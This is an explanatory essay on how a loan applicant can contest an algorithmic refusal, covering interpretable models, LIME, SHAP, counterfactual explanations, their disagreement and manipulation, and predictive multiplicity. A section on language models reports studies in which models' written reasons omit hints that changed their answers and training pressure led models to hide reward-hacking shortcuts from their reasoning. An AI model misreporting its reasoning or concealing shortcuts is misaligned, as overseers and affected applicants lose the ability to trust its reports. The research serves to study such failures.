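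According to Selbst and Barocas, someone who wants to know why the rules are what they are has to look at how the developers made the model, including the options they considered and rejected. Loi and colleagues make a related proposal, called design publicity, in which the deployer would publish the goal of the system, how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system achieves it. Ana's lender might say that it wants to avoid losses, that it counts three missed instalments as a default, and that nine in ten of its borrowers repay. Ana could dispute any of this without seeing the formula, for instance by pointing out that three late instalments are not the same as a loss.

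Design publicity would be less useful to an applicant contesting her own refusal. Loi and colleagues argue from the standpoint of society as a whole that when a deployer consistently uses a model with justifiable goals and adequate performance, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. This argument gives an applicant who would have repaid a defence of the system, but no reason to reverse her refusal.

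### Four combinations

Ana's lender could produce every combination of visible or hidden internals with an interpretable or uninterpretable output.

| What the lender uses and sends | Visible internals | Interpretable output | What Ana learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short published scorecard, with her entries filled in | Yes | Yes | She was 7 points short, and the postcode cost her 10 |
| An open-weight language model, with the word "refuse" | Yes | No | She can download billions of numbers but not find out what counted |
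| A sealed model, with clear and true reasons | No | Yes | The lender would have approved her with a different postcode |
| A sealed model, with the figure "6.1342%" | No | No | Something about her came out at about 6% |

The published scorecard gives Ana the most, though only because she can add up and because the lender included her own entries.

The language model could easily write her a paragraph of reasons to go with its recommendation. But if those reasons don't reflect the factors the recommendation depended on, she still doesn't know what those factors were, however clear the paragraph is.

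The same problem affects the sealed model with reasons. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST report, separates two requirements. An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipient understands it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. A letter can meet either requirement without meeting the other. If Ana's lender blamed her income when her postcode was the actual reason, she would understand the letter but be wrong about why she was refused. The table therefore specifies true reasons, even though Ana cannot confirm them herself.

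A diagram in Broniatowski's report gives a probability of 6.1342%. The figure is very precise, but it means little to Ana unless she knows what it is the probability of, what period it covers, and which values the lender accepts.

### Whether understanding has to rest on the internals

Critics can object that the sealed model with reasons does not separate the two properties. If an interpretable output includes what the decision rests on, then the facts that make the output true are inside the model. Ana has only the lender's word for them, and the lender would prefer that she drop the matter. Babic and Cohen make this objection in criticizing explainable AI, which they think has very little value for legislators who want transparent decisions. They would rather use interpretable models where suitable and openly accept any loss of accuracy. Selbst and Barocas also hold that people must be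 able to understand a model before they can judge whether its rules make sense.

Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's functionality, meaning the calculations inside it, from its behaviour, meaning the outputs that users and affected people see. A person can sometimes explain one output by identifying a single critical value, without understanding all the relationships and weights in the model. Ana's lender could run her file again with an unlisted postcode and everything else unchanged. If the refusal became an approval, the lender would know that the postcode had made the difference, even if the model were a forest with two million end points that nobody had read.

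Whoever does the rerun needs access to a working copy of the model, but nobody has to read its internals. Ana doesn't need access herself, as long as someone she has reason to trust does the rerun. Drivers rely on warning lights in much the same way, and those who doubt one can go to another garage.

The objection is therefore right that reasons deserve little trust unless somebody can test them against the model, and the lender should not be the only one able to do so. It is wrong about understanding, because Ana can understand a true statement about her postcode without knowing how the model works, just as a patient can understand a diagnosis without being able to read the scan. A stronger version of the objection applies to the postcode deduction as a general policy, since one rerun shows that the deduction changed her result but does not show whether the lender should be making it.

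### What people do with a model they can see

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a simple model helps them use it well and notice its mistakes. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These participants had nothing at stake in the model's output. In the researchers' view, nobody can observe interpretability directly, so a developer who changes how many inputs a model has, or whether its coefficients are displayed, has to measure what people do differently as a result.

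In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. One group had no help. The other four each had a linear model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which the two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model. After ten practice flats, participants worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

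People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so a short visible model was easier to follow. But on ordinary flats, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the hidden eight-input version, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms about $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the inflated price less than those who couldn't. For the flat with two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model. People who had no model came closest to that flat's real price.

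The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices at ordinary American levels, and gave similar results. The third did not reproduce the harm. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve flats on their own before hearing about any model, and afterwards those who saw the coefficients corrected the errors as well as anyone else. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people in the earlier experiments from how unusual the flat was. Alternatively, participants may have stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict.

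The fourth experiment tested the distraction theory with 800 people and no guessing step. Half the participants saw a red message saying that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who couldn't, but with the message there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people from the flat, and it makes the guessing step alone an unlikely explanation.

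These participants were more like a loan officer with a score on the screen than like Ana. The results suggest that if she asks for a review, the officer should read her file and form a view before looking at the score. Ana already knows that she has two years' salary in savings, so she may be less likely to be distracted from what is unusual about her case. However, the experiments did not test people on decisions about themselves.

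Seeing the model's coefficients did help the researchers, who were experts looking for a weakness, to find errors. They noticed that the model would overvalue bathrooms and used this to design the odd flats, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same coefficients hindered lay people who were trying to price a flat. All four experiments used one kind of model on one kind of problem, so the size of either effect could be quite different in lending.

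Expertise alone is not enough to interpret an output. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from US census data. The researchers had deliberately damaged the data, for example by changing the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, which made the predictions spike at that age. Six participants had an additive model and could see its curves. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a tool that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

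The task contained six kinds of problem, and participants found 2.5 on average. Only four of the eleven saw anything wrong with the ages. The participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed roughly half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for use. More experienced respondents were less inclined to approve it based on nonsensical charts.

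People with the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were nonsense. That supports Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation, although the two groups had different models as well as different charts. The respondents were professionals assessing a model they might deploy themselves. An expert working for Ana would at least have a reason to look for faults.

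### Judging whether a prediction is fair

Pricing a flat has a right answer, but Ana's complaint about her postcode is about fairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied how the form of an explanation affects judgements of fairness. They asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers, again paid stand-ins, to assess predictions of whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A simple model that included race as an input made the predictions from data about people the county had scored with COMPAS. For half the participants, the researchers had first processed the data to reduce the effect of race.

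Each participant saw explanations in only one of four styles, which Ana's lender could imitate like this:

| Style | What Ana's letter might say |
|---|---|
| Weights of the inputs | Years in job: ++. Missed payments: −−−. Listed postcode: −− |
| Figures for each group | Of past borrowers in listed postcodes, 25% defaulted |
| Change that would reverse the result | With a different postcode, you would have been approved |
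| Similar cases | Of past borrowers with a record like yours, 80% repaid |

Each participant judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. The researchers picked two of the six from a small set of borderline cases in which the model built on the unprocessed data would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant had been of another race.

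People rated those cases as less fair than the others, and the unprocessed model as less fair than the processed one. The two explanation styles that dealt with the individual case (similar cases and the reversing change) exposed the difference between defendants better than the two general ones. The reversing change appeared to work best, as expected, since it showed participants directly that race had decided the outcome. But that advantage was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for each participant's existing view on using race.

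A third of the participants thought considering race was fair or neutral. They did not rate the unprocessed model as less fair, and learning that a defendant's race had reversed the prediction did not bother them the way it bothered the rest. Everyone learned the same fact from the explanation, but whether they saw it as grounds for objection depended on their own standards. Similarly, one applicant would read the sentence about the postcode in Ana's letter as proof of discrimination, while another would think it natural for lenders to look at where people live.

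General explanations also raised the fairness ratings of participants who already trusted machine learning. A lender that measured its success by how fair customers found its letters could therefore improve its score by changing the style of explanation, without changing any decisions. Fairness ratings are a poor test of whether recipients can interpret an output well enough to find what is wrong, which they need to do to challenge a decision.

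Participants' written comments are more useful here, though the researchers sorted them into themes and did not test them statistically. People who saw the weights discussed how much each factor should count. Few participants suspected that the underlying data were biased, and almost all of those who did had seen group figures or similar cases. Several objected that the model left out factors they considered relevant, such as how recent a defendant's convictions were, much as Ana complains that the formula ignores her savings. When a lender chooses the style of its letters, it also influences which objections occur to recipients. An applicant who reads only that another postcode would have got her the loan has little reason to ask where the lender's figures on defaults came from.

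## Explanations produced after the decision, and whether they are true to the model

A lender that scores applicants with a forest of 500 decision trees has no list of reasons to copy into a refusal letter, but it can use a second program that runs the forest on many inputs and summarises how the score changes. This summary is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the decision. Like rerunning Ana's file, producing the summary usually requires only a working copy of the model, not access to its internals.

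The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. Ana's formula is a good test of all three because anyone can check their results against it. Suppose her lender keeps the formula secret and uses a program to explain her 63 points.

### Explaining Ana's refusal

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks for a simple formula that imitates the model for people like Ana and may be wrong about everyone else. The program makes many altered copies of her file, for example with an extra year in the job or a few hundred euros less income. It runs each copy through the lender's model, gives more weight to copies that resemble Ana's real file, and fits a weighted sum to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

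Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is its weight. The full method also penalises g for using many inputs.

Because Ana's formula is a weighted sum, LIME can recover its weights exactly. With a forest, the result depends on how widely the copies vary. For example, a forest might give the same score to every income between 2,600 and 3,400 euros and a higher score above that. If only copies within 300 euros of Ana's income count, LIME shows that income has no effect. If copies with incomes up to 6,000 euros count, it shows that higher income raises the score. Both results are correct for their ranges, and the developer chooses the range.

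SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works out each input's share of the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between Ana's score and the average score of a reference group:

Ana's score = average score + Φ(years) + Φ(income) + Φ(missed payments) + Φ(postcode)

Each Φ is one input's share. To calculate it, the program takes the file of someone in the reference group, swaps in Ana's entries one at a time, and records how the score changes with each swap. It then averages these changes over every order of swapping and every member of the group. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that the shares are easy to read when a model adds up separate terms, as Ana's does. Each share is then the points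 she gets for her entry minus the group's average points for that input.

Suppose the lender's applicants average 6 years in their jobs, 3,400 euros in earnings and 0.4 missed payments, and 30% of them live in listed postcodes. Their average score is 70. Applicants from the listed postcodes average 7 years, 3,200 euros and 0.4 missed payments, which gives them an average score of 64.

| Input | Ana's share, compared with all applicants | Ana's share, compared with applicants from listed postcodes |
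|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −4 | −6 |
| Income | −2 | −1 |
| Missed payments | +6 | +6 |
| Postcode | −7 | 0 |
| Difference from the average score | −7 | −1 |

Compared with all applicants, Ana loses most through her postcode. Her neighbours all have the same deduction, so when she is compared with them, she loses nothing through it and her main problem appears to be her short time in the job. The arithmetic is correct in both columns, so a lender could truthfully report a postcode share of zero even though the postcode took ten points off her score and lost her the loan. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the same effect in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, using artificial data with two population groups. Changing the reference group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

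Counterfactual search, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, looks for the smallest change to Ana's file that would reverse the decision. If x is her file, the program looks for another file x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), provided that f(x′) ≥ 70

Any of several changes would change the decision, including 1,400 euros more a month, another postcode, or two more years in her job plus 600 euros more a month. Which change is smallest depends on how the program compares euros, years and postcodes. Developers often divide each change by the typical spread among applicants. If that is 2,000 euros for income and 4 years for time in a job, then 1,400 euros counts as 0.7, and the three and a half years she would need without a raise count as about 0.9. A move to another postcode has no natural size, so the developer has to choose one. The search returns the income change if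 the move counts as 1, but returns the move if it counts as 0.5.

Ana might therefore read "We would have approved your loan if you earned 1,400 euros more a month" or "We would have approved your loan if you lived in another postcode." Both sentences are true, but only the second suggests that she may have grounds for a complaint. Real lenders could have far more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts about each.

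### What faithfulness is and how to measure it

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. A counterfactual explanation is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered file. Explanations that assign weights or shares to the inputs are harder to check, and researchers have tried several methods.

One test is to compare the explanation with a model whose workings are already known. This works for Ana's formula, but *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people use explanation methods on models for which nobody has the right answer. Another test, Remove and Retrain, deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and trains the model again. If accuracy hardly falls, the explanation probably named the wrong inputs. An outsider can't do this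 without the training data, and the retrained model is no longer the one that refused Ana. A developer can also check how well LIME's simple formula predicts the model's scores on fresh copies of her file. A bad fit discredits the explanation, and even a good fit shows only that the explanation holds within the range of those copies.

Bordt and colleagues argue that tests like these can rule out methods that ignore the model, but cannot establish which of two reasonable methods is more correct. In their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision for an explanation to match. An explanation's appearance is also no guide to whether the model has learned anything. They trained one classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, which gave it nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

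An explanation can also be faithful and still leave things out. The sentence about Ana's income is true, because a higher income would have got her the loan. Even a faithful explanation is seldom enough to reverse a decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue.

### How far the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One data scientist remembered a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

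The researchers turned such complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those that push the result in the same direction. In Ana's case, LIME puts missed payments first (−15) and the postcode second (−10), while SHAP, using all applicants as the reference group, puts the postcode first (−7) and missed payments second (+6). The top two inputs are the same but in reverse order, so feature agreement is 100% and rank agreement is zero. Sign agreement is 50% because only the postcode has the same sign in both. Neither method has made a mistake. LIME's −15 is how much a missed payment would lower her result, and SHAP's +6 is how much her clean record raises it compared with the average applicant's record, so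 a reader who took both numbers as "the importance of missed payments" would be confused.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how sensitive a neural network's output is to small changes in each input. In one test, on a network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, the methods agreed more on which five inputs mattered most than on their order. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the German Credit data, which have more inputs. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

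Agreement was even lower for text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches of the image. The figures therefore don't give a rate of disagreement that applies to every lender.

The study also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

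*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with the developer controlling how much they agree. This would spare data scientists some confusion. But when a model has been trained this way, agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that either is right.

### Explanations from an opponent

Conflicting explanations do little harm when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault can try five methods and investigate whatever looks odd. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with an adversarial one, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. Ana's dispute is adversarial. Her lender chooses the method, its settings and the reference group, and she sees only the result.

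The lender can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably between the two. In an experiment with a typical person from the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a model built from many trees also worked for logistic regression. A lender with two similarly accurate models could pick the one with the more convenient explanations without lying.

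They conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the lender's explanations. Even checking whether an explanation matches the model requires permission to run the model, and an examiner with that permission can test the model directly for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator who can run thousands of files through the model, but it is less helpful to Ana, who cannot run any. A true sentence about her postcode is the one her lender has least reason to send, but it would at least give her something to take to the regulator.

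The argument is also stronger against some explanations than others. If no single way of dividing the credit among inputs is correct, nobody can prove that a lender's SHAP shares are wrong. A counterfactual explanation is either true or false, so the dispute is about which ones the lender must disclose. A regulator could settle that dispute by prescribing the method, the reference group and certain questions the lender must answer, such as whether another postcode would have changed the result. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable defaults, but prescribing any reasonable default would stop the lender from choosing whichever suits it.

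They expect simple, readable models to escape much of their criticism, though they knew of no research testing such models in adversarial settings. Ana's case suggests that simplicity alone is not enough. Her lender's formula has only four terms, but while it stays secret, the lender can still choose which true counterfactual to send her. If the lender published the formula, she could work out the others herself.

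Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, consider whether someone in Ana's position could at least catch a lie. They compare a company's remote model to a bouncer at a club. A bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour will give another reason, such as his trainers. The man knows that he is wearing trainers and that he was turned away, but he cannot see whether the bouncer turns away everyone in trainers. Similarly, Ana knows that she earns 3,000 euros and that the lender refused her, but not whether it approves people like her who earn 4,400.

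Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out a hidden discriminatory reason. Contradictions between several explanations could expose the company, but they found that a user has little chance of spotting them in practical settings. Researchers have shown that deployers can produce explanations that hide a biased rule. The traditional way to test whether a bouncer discriminates is to send several people to the door who differ only in the suspected characteristic and compare his decisions, ignoring the reasons he gives.

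### Language models that state their own reasons

The reasons a language model writes for its answer may not reflect what the answer depended on. The same is true of the chain of thought, a written working-out that many models produce before the answer. A lender that uses a language model may therefore still need a separate explanation method.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reflect how they reach their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

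Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Someone who sees only the final answer may learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A letter based on the final answer would have left out the hint in about two thirds of cases. If Ana's lender used such a model, she should ask for the stored working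 as well as the letter. However, the rates varied widely between models and kinds of hint, and they might be different for a postcode in a loan file than for a planted hint.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. A model may learn to get a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the pressure to score highly also acted on the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant. A developer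 who penalised a lending model for writing about postcodes might likewise get a model that still used them but no longer mentioned doing so.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to act as loan officers on 2,500 artificial applications, and also tested hiring and university admissions. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested characteristics that might affect decisions. For each characteristic, software created two versions of an application, one where it was present or more prominent and one where it was absent or weaker. The researchers then counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If significantly more changes went one way than the other, the characteristic was influencing decisions. They called the influence unverbalised if the model cited the characteristic as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses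 they checked from the pairs with changed decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, a net difference of about 90 applications in 2,500. Religion appeared among its stated reasons in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair, adding a sentence about religious affiliation turned a refusal into an approval. The model justified the refusal by calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and the approval by arguing that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

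An applicant who received only the refusal would check her debts and find the figure correct. Rerunning her own file would probably not reveal the bias either, because an effect of 3.7 points changes few individual decisions. Finding it took thousands of paired applications but no access to the model's internals. The result for religion is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a third of the reported biases are less certain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to judge whether a particular shift is unfair. The models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

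### Documented and verified explanations

Bordt and von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, also co-wrote Explanation Cards with Günther and others. The paper proposes that anyone who provides an explanation should attach a plain statement of which conclusions it supports. If Ana reads that 1,400 euros more a month would have got her the loan, she will assume that 1,600 would also have been enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions can be false if the model is a forest.

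A card for a counterfactual explanation shows how far each input can vary before the applicant would no longer get the promised approval. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if each input has a range around its new value and every combination of values within those ranges leads to approval. They also consider whether the same change would work for similar applicants. They prove that a counterfactual with neither property gives no reliable information about how the model behaves, even if it is true. Ana's card could show that any income of at least 4,400 euros is enough, as long as she misses no payments and her time in the job does not fall.

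Their example comes from a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The card advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks and warns that this advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a current account. She might well ask why opening an account should put a loan at risk, so a card written for recourse can also expose a questionable rule.

The card for SHAP addresses a different misreading, in which a doctor sees that a model's SHAP share for age is higher among older patients and concludes that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the age input, because the shares of other inputs can change too. The card shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction that a new age produces among the 50 most similar patients. If these are far apart, the doctor should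 not read the shares as the effect of age.

Günther and colleagues leave user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether applicants would understand the cards. The provider also writes the card and chooses the explanation on it, so a card could describe Ana's income accurately in every detail without mentioning her postcode.

Huang and Grote would give some of that choice to the applicant by letting her test a limited number of her own counterfactuals on the model. Ana would have to think of trying another postcode and would still depend on the lender to run the real model.

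Cryptography could reduce that dependence. Le Merrer and Trédan call for protocols that make explanations provable, and for systems in which users pool their observations to find contradictions. In one design, the lender publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. With each decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it. Ana's adviser could use the proof to confirm that her score and explanation came from the committed model. Yadav and colleagues built a system of this kind for LIME in *ExpProof* (2025).

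Such a proof would prevent the lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. It would not correct a file that listed 4 years instead of 8, and it could be valid for a SHAP calculation with a convenient reference group, as long as the arithmetic was right. For a language model, it could prove that the model wrote the reasons in Ana's letter, but not that the refusal depended on them.

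## What evidence is enough to overturn one person's decision

Even if an independent expert confirmed that the explanation in Ana's letter was faithful, her lender could accept the explanation and still refuse her. She would know what the decision depended on, but not whether it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. They start from the lender's standards because most of these disputes will probably end in negotiation rather than reach court, and in negotiation Ana can at least hold the lender to its stated aims.

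### Four levels of error

Their account gives names to the three decisions that a lender might make: with perfect foresight, with perfect statistics, and in practice. If 1 means a loan and 0 a refusal, then:

normatively correct decision: d* = y

epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

As before, y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x and p are her true features and true probability of repayment, and τ is the threshold. The lender has only its estimate p̂ and its file x̃. "Normative" refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, not to moral rightness. "Epistemic" means about knowledge.

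A loan refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if a lender with a correct file and the true probabilities would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people similar to the applicant.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts the model never considered |
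| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify a loan | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone like her | Some explanations that clash with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone like her | Other explanations that clash with a sound intuition |

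If the file is accurate, epistemic contestability implies both levels below it. A wrong decision about Ana is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, and a wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. Neither implication holds in reverse. Normative contestability is at the top because it is the strongest reason to reverse a decision, but it doesn't imply the other levels, because some people whom even perfect statistics would reject do repay.

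### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Selbst and Barocas proposed that people could find errors by comparing a model's explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues examine the best case for this idea, in which the person's intuition is correct. In one of their examples, a decision tree rejected an applicant in the German Credit data who asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. This conflicts with two sensible rules, that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that a larger loan should not be easier to get.

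If the two requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the larger loan. In that case, the applicant has found a real error and still has no claim to the money.

Showing that a model treats similar applicants differently may not be enough to overturn a refusal. Suppose each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender requires a probability above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. It therefore refuses an applicant at 0.2 and approves one at 0.26. The refused applicant can rightly complain that the two cases are almost the same, but her true chance of repaying is only 20%, so her refusal is correct and the other applicant's approval is the mistake.

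A clash with LIME can show even less. Around x = 0.6, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The estimates are wrong, but everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7 still gets the loan they should. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a clash reveals a wrong estimate nearby if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a wrong decision.

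The result is similar for anchors, which are short rules that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people. For people like Ana, a listed postcode and less than six years in the job might be enough for a refusal. If five years in a job without a missed payment is sufficient reason for a loan, the model is wrong about anyone who meets that standard and also fits the refusal rule. Ana has been in her job for only four years, so she doesn't meet the standard, and this conflict doesn't show that her own refusal was wrong.

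Intuitions can also be mistaken. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work. The German example involved a poor model, a decision tree with no limit on its growth. It was right about 68% of the test cases, but 70% of applicants in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have done about as well. Most models are wrong about some people, and a lender can admit that without reopening a particular case.

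### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices that the data do not determine, from the type of model to the random numbers that start its training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different results. This is called predictive multiplicity. For example, Ana's lender might repeat its development process with different choices and get ten equally accurate models, four of which approve her.

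If the epistemically correct decision is to approve her, six of the ten are wrong. If it is to refuse her, four are wrong. Either way, at least four in ten are wrong about Ana. The general bound from Freiesleben and colleagues is:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

The bound assumes that Ana's file is accurate and that the lender's model is a random draw from the equally good models. A lender with good reason to think its model is better than the others can reject the second assumption.

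The 40% bound is the minimum risk of error before anyone knows which model the lender will use. It doesn't show that Ana's refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If Ana should be refused, the four approvals are the mistakes and her refusal is correct. The bound would also be 40% if six of the ten models had approved her. Because it can't exceed 50%, it can never establish that an error is more likely than not.

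Ten models are also a small sample. If four of the ten approve Ana, the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. How the models are chosen matters too. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that an interested party can pick whichever equally accurate model gives the result it wants. One of their remedies is to make developers register in advance how they will choose a model. Ana's own expert could likewise pick models that favour her, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models drawn at random and built without reference to the applicant's features.

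Models can disagree about Ana for different reasons. If all ten score her within a point or two of the threshold, hers is a close case and small differences decide it. If their scores range from 40 to 95, the data provide little information about people like her. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models sometimes agree on a wrong prediction, which suggests a bias they all share.

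How often disagreement between equally good models affects real people depends on the system. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many such models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that disagreement is far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

Ana can fairly say that the lender has no better evidence for the model that refused her than for the four that approved her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier term for this problem, a "crisis of justifiability". The lender can reply that it has to use some model and that most of the models agree with the one it chose. Disagreement between models is therefore a better reason for human review than for automatic reversal. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend roughly this use of disagreement in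 *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They would have developers measure how much models conflict for each individual and give the results to deployers, who could then judge whether the output is reliable enough to use for that person.

### When the file is wrong

Ben applies to the same lender. He has been in his job for 6 years, earns 2,600 euros a month and lives in an unlisted postcode. His file shows one missed payment, which the lender recorded in error. His score is 50 + 12 + 13 − 15 = 60, so he doesn't get the loan. Without the false entry he would score 75, five points more than he needs.

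Ben has to prove both that the entry is wrong and that it changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model itself is right and correcting the file reverses the decision, the original decision is epistemically contestable.

That is a strong assumption, but the lender can't credibly dispute it. If the lender says that a score of 75 might be misleading, Ben can ask why it trusted a score of 60. He can also point out that everyone else with 75 points gets a loan. Wrong data is therefore the most decisive of the three kinds of evidence, and Ben can use it without understanding the model. He needs to see his file, prove the error (with bank statements, for example) and have someone run the model on the corrected file.

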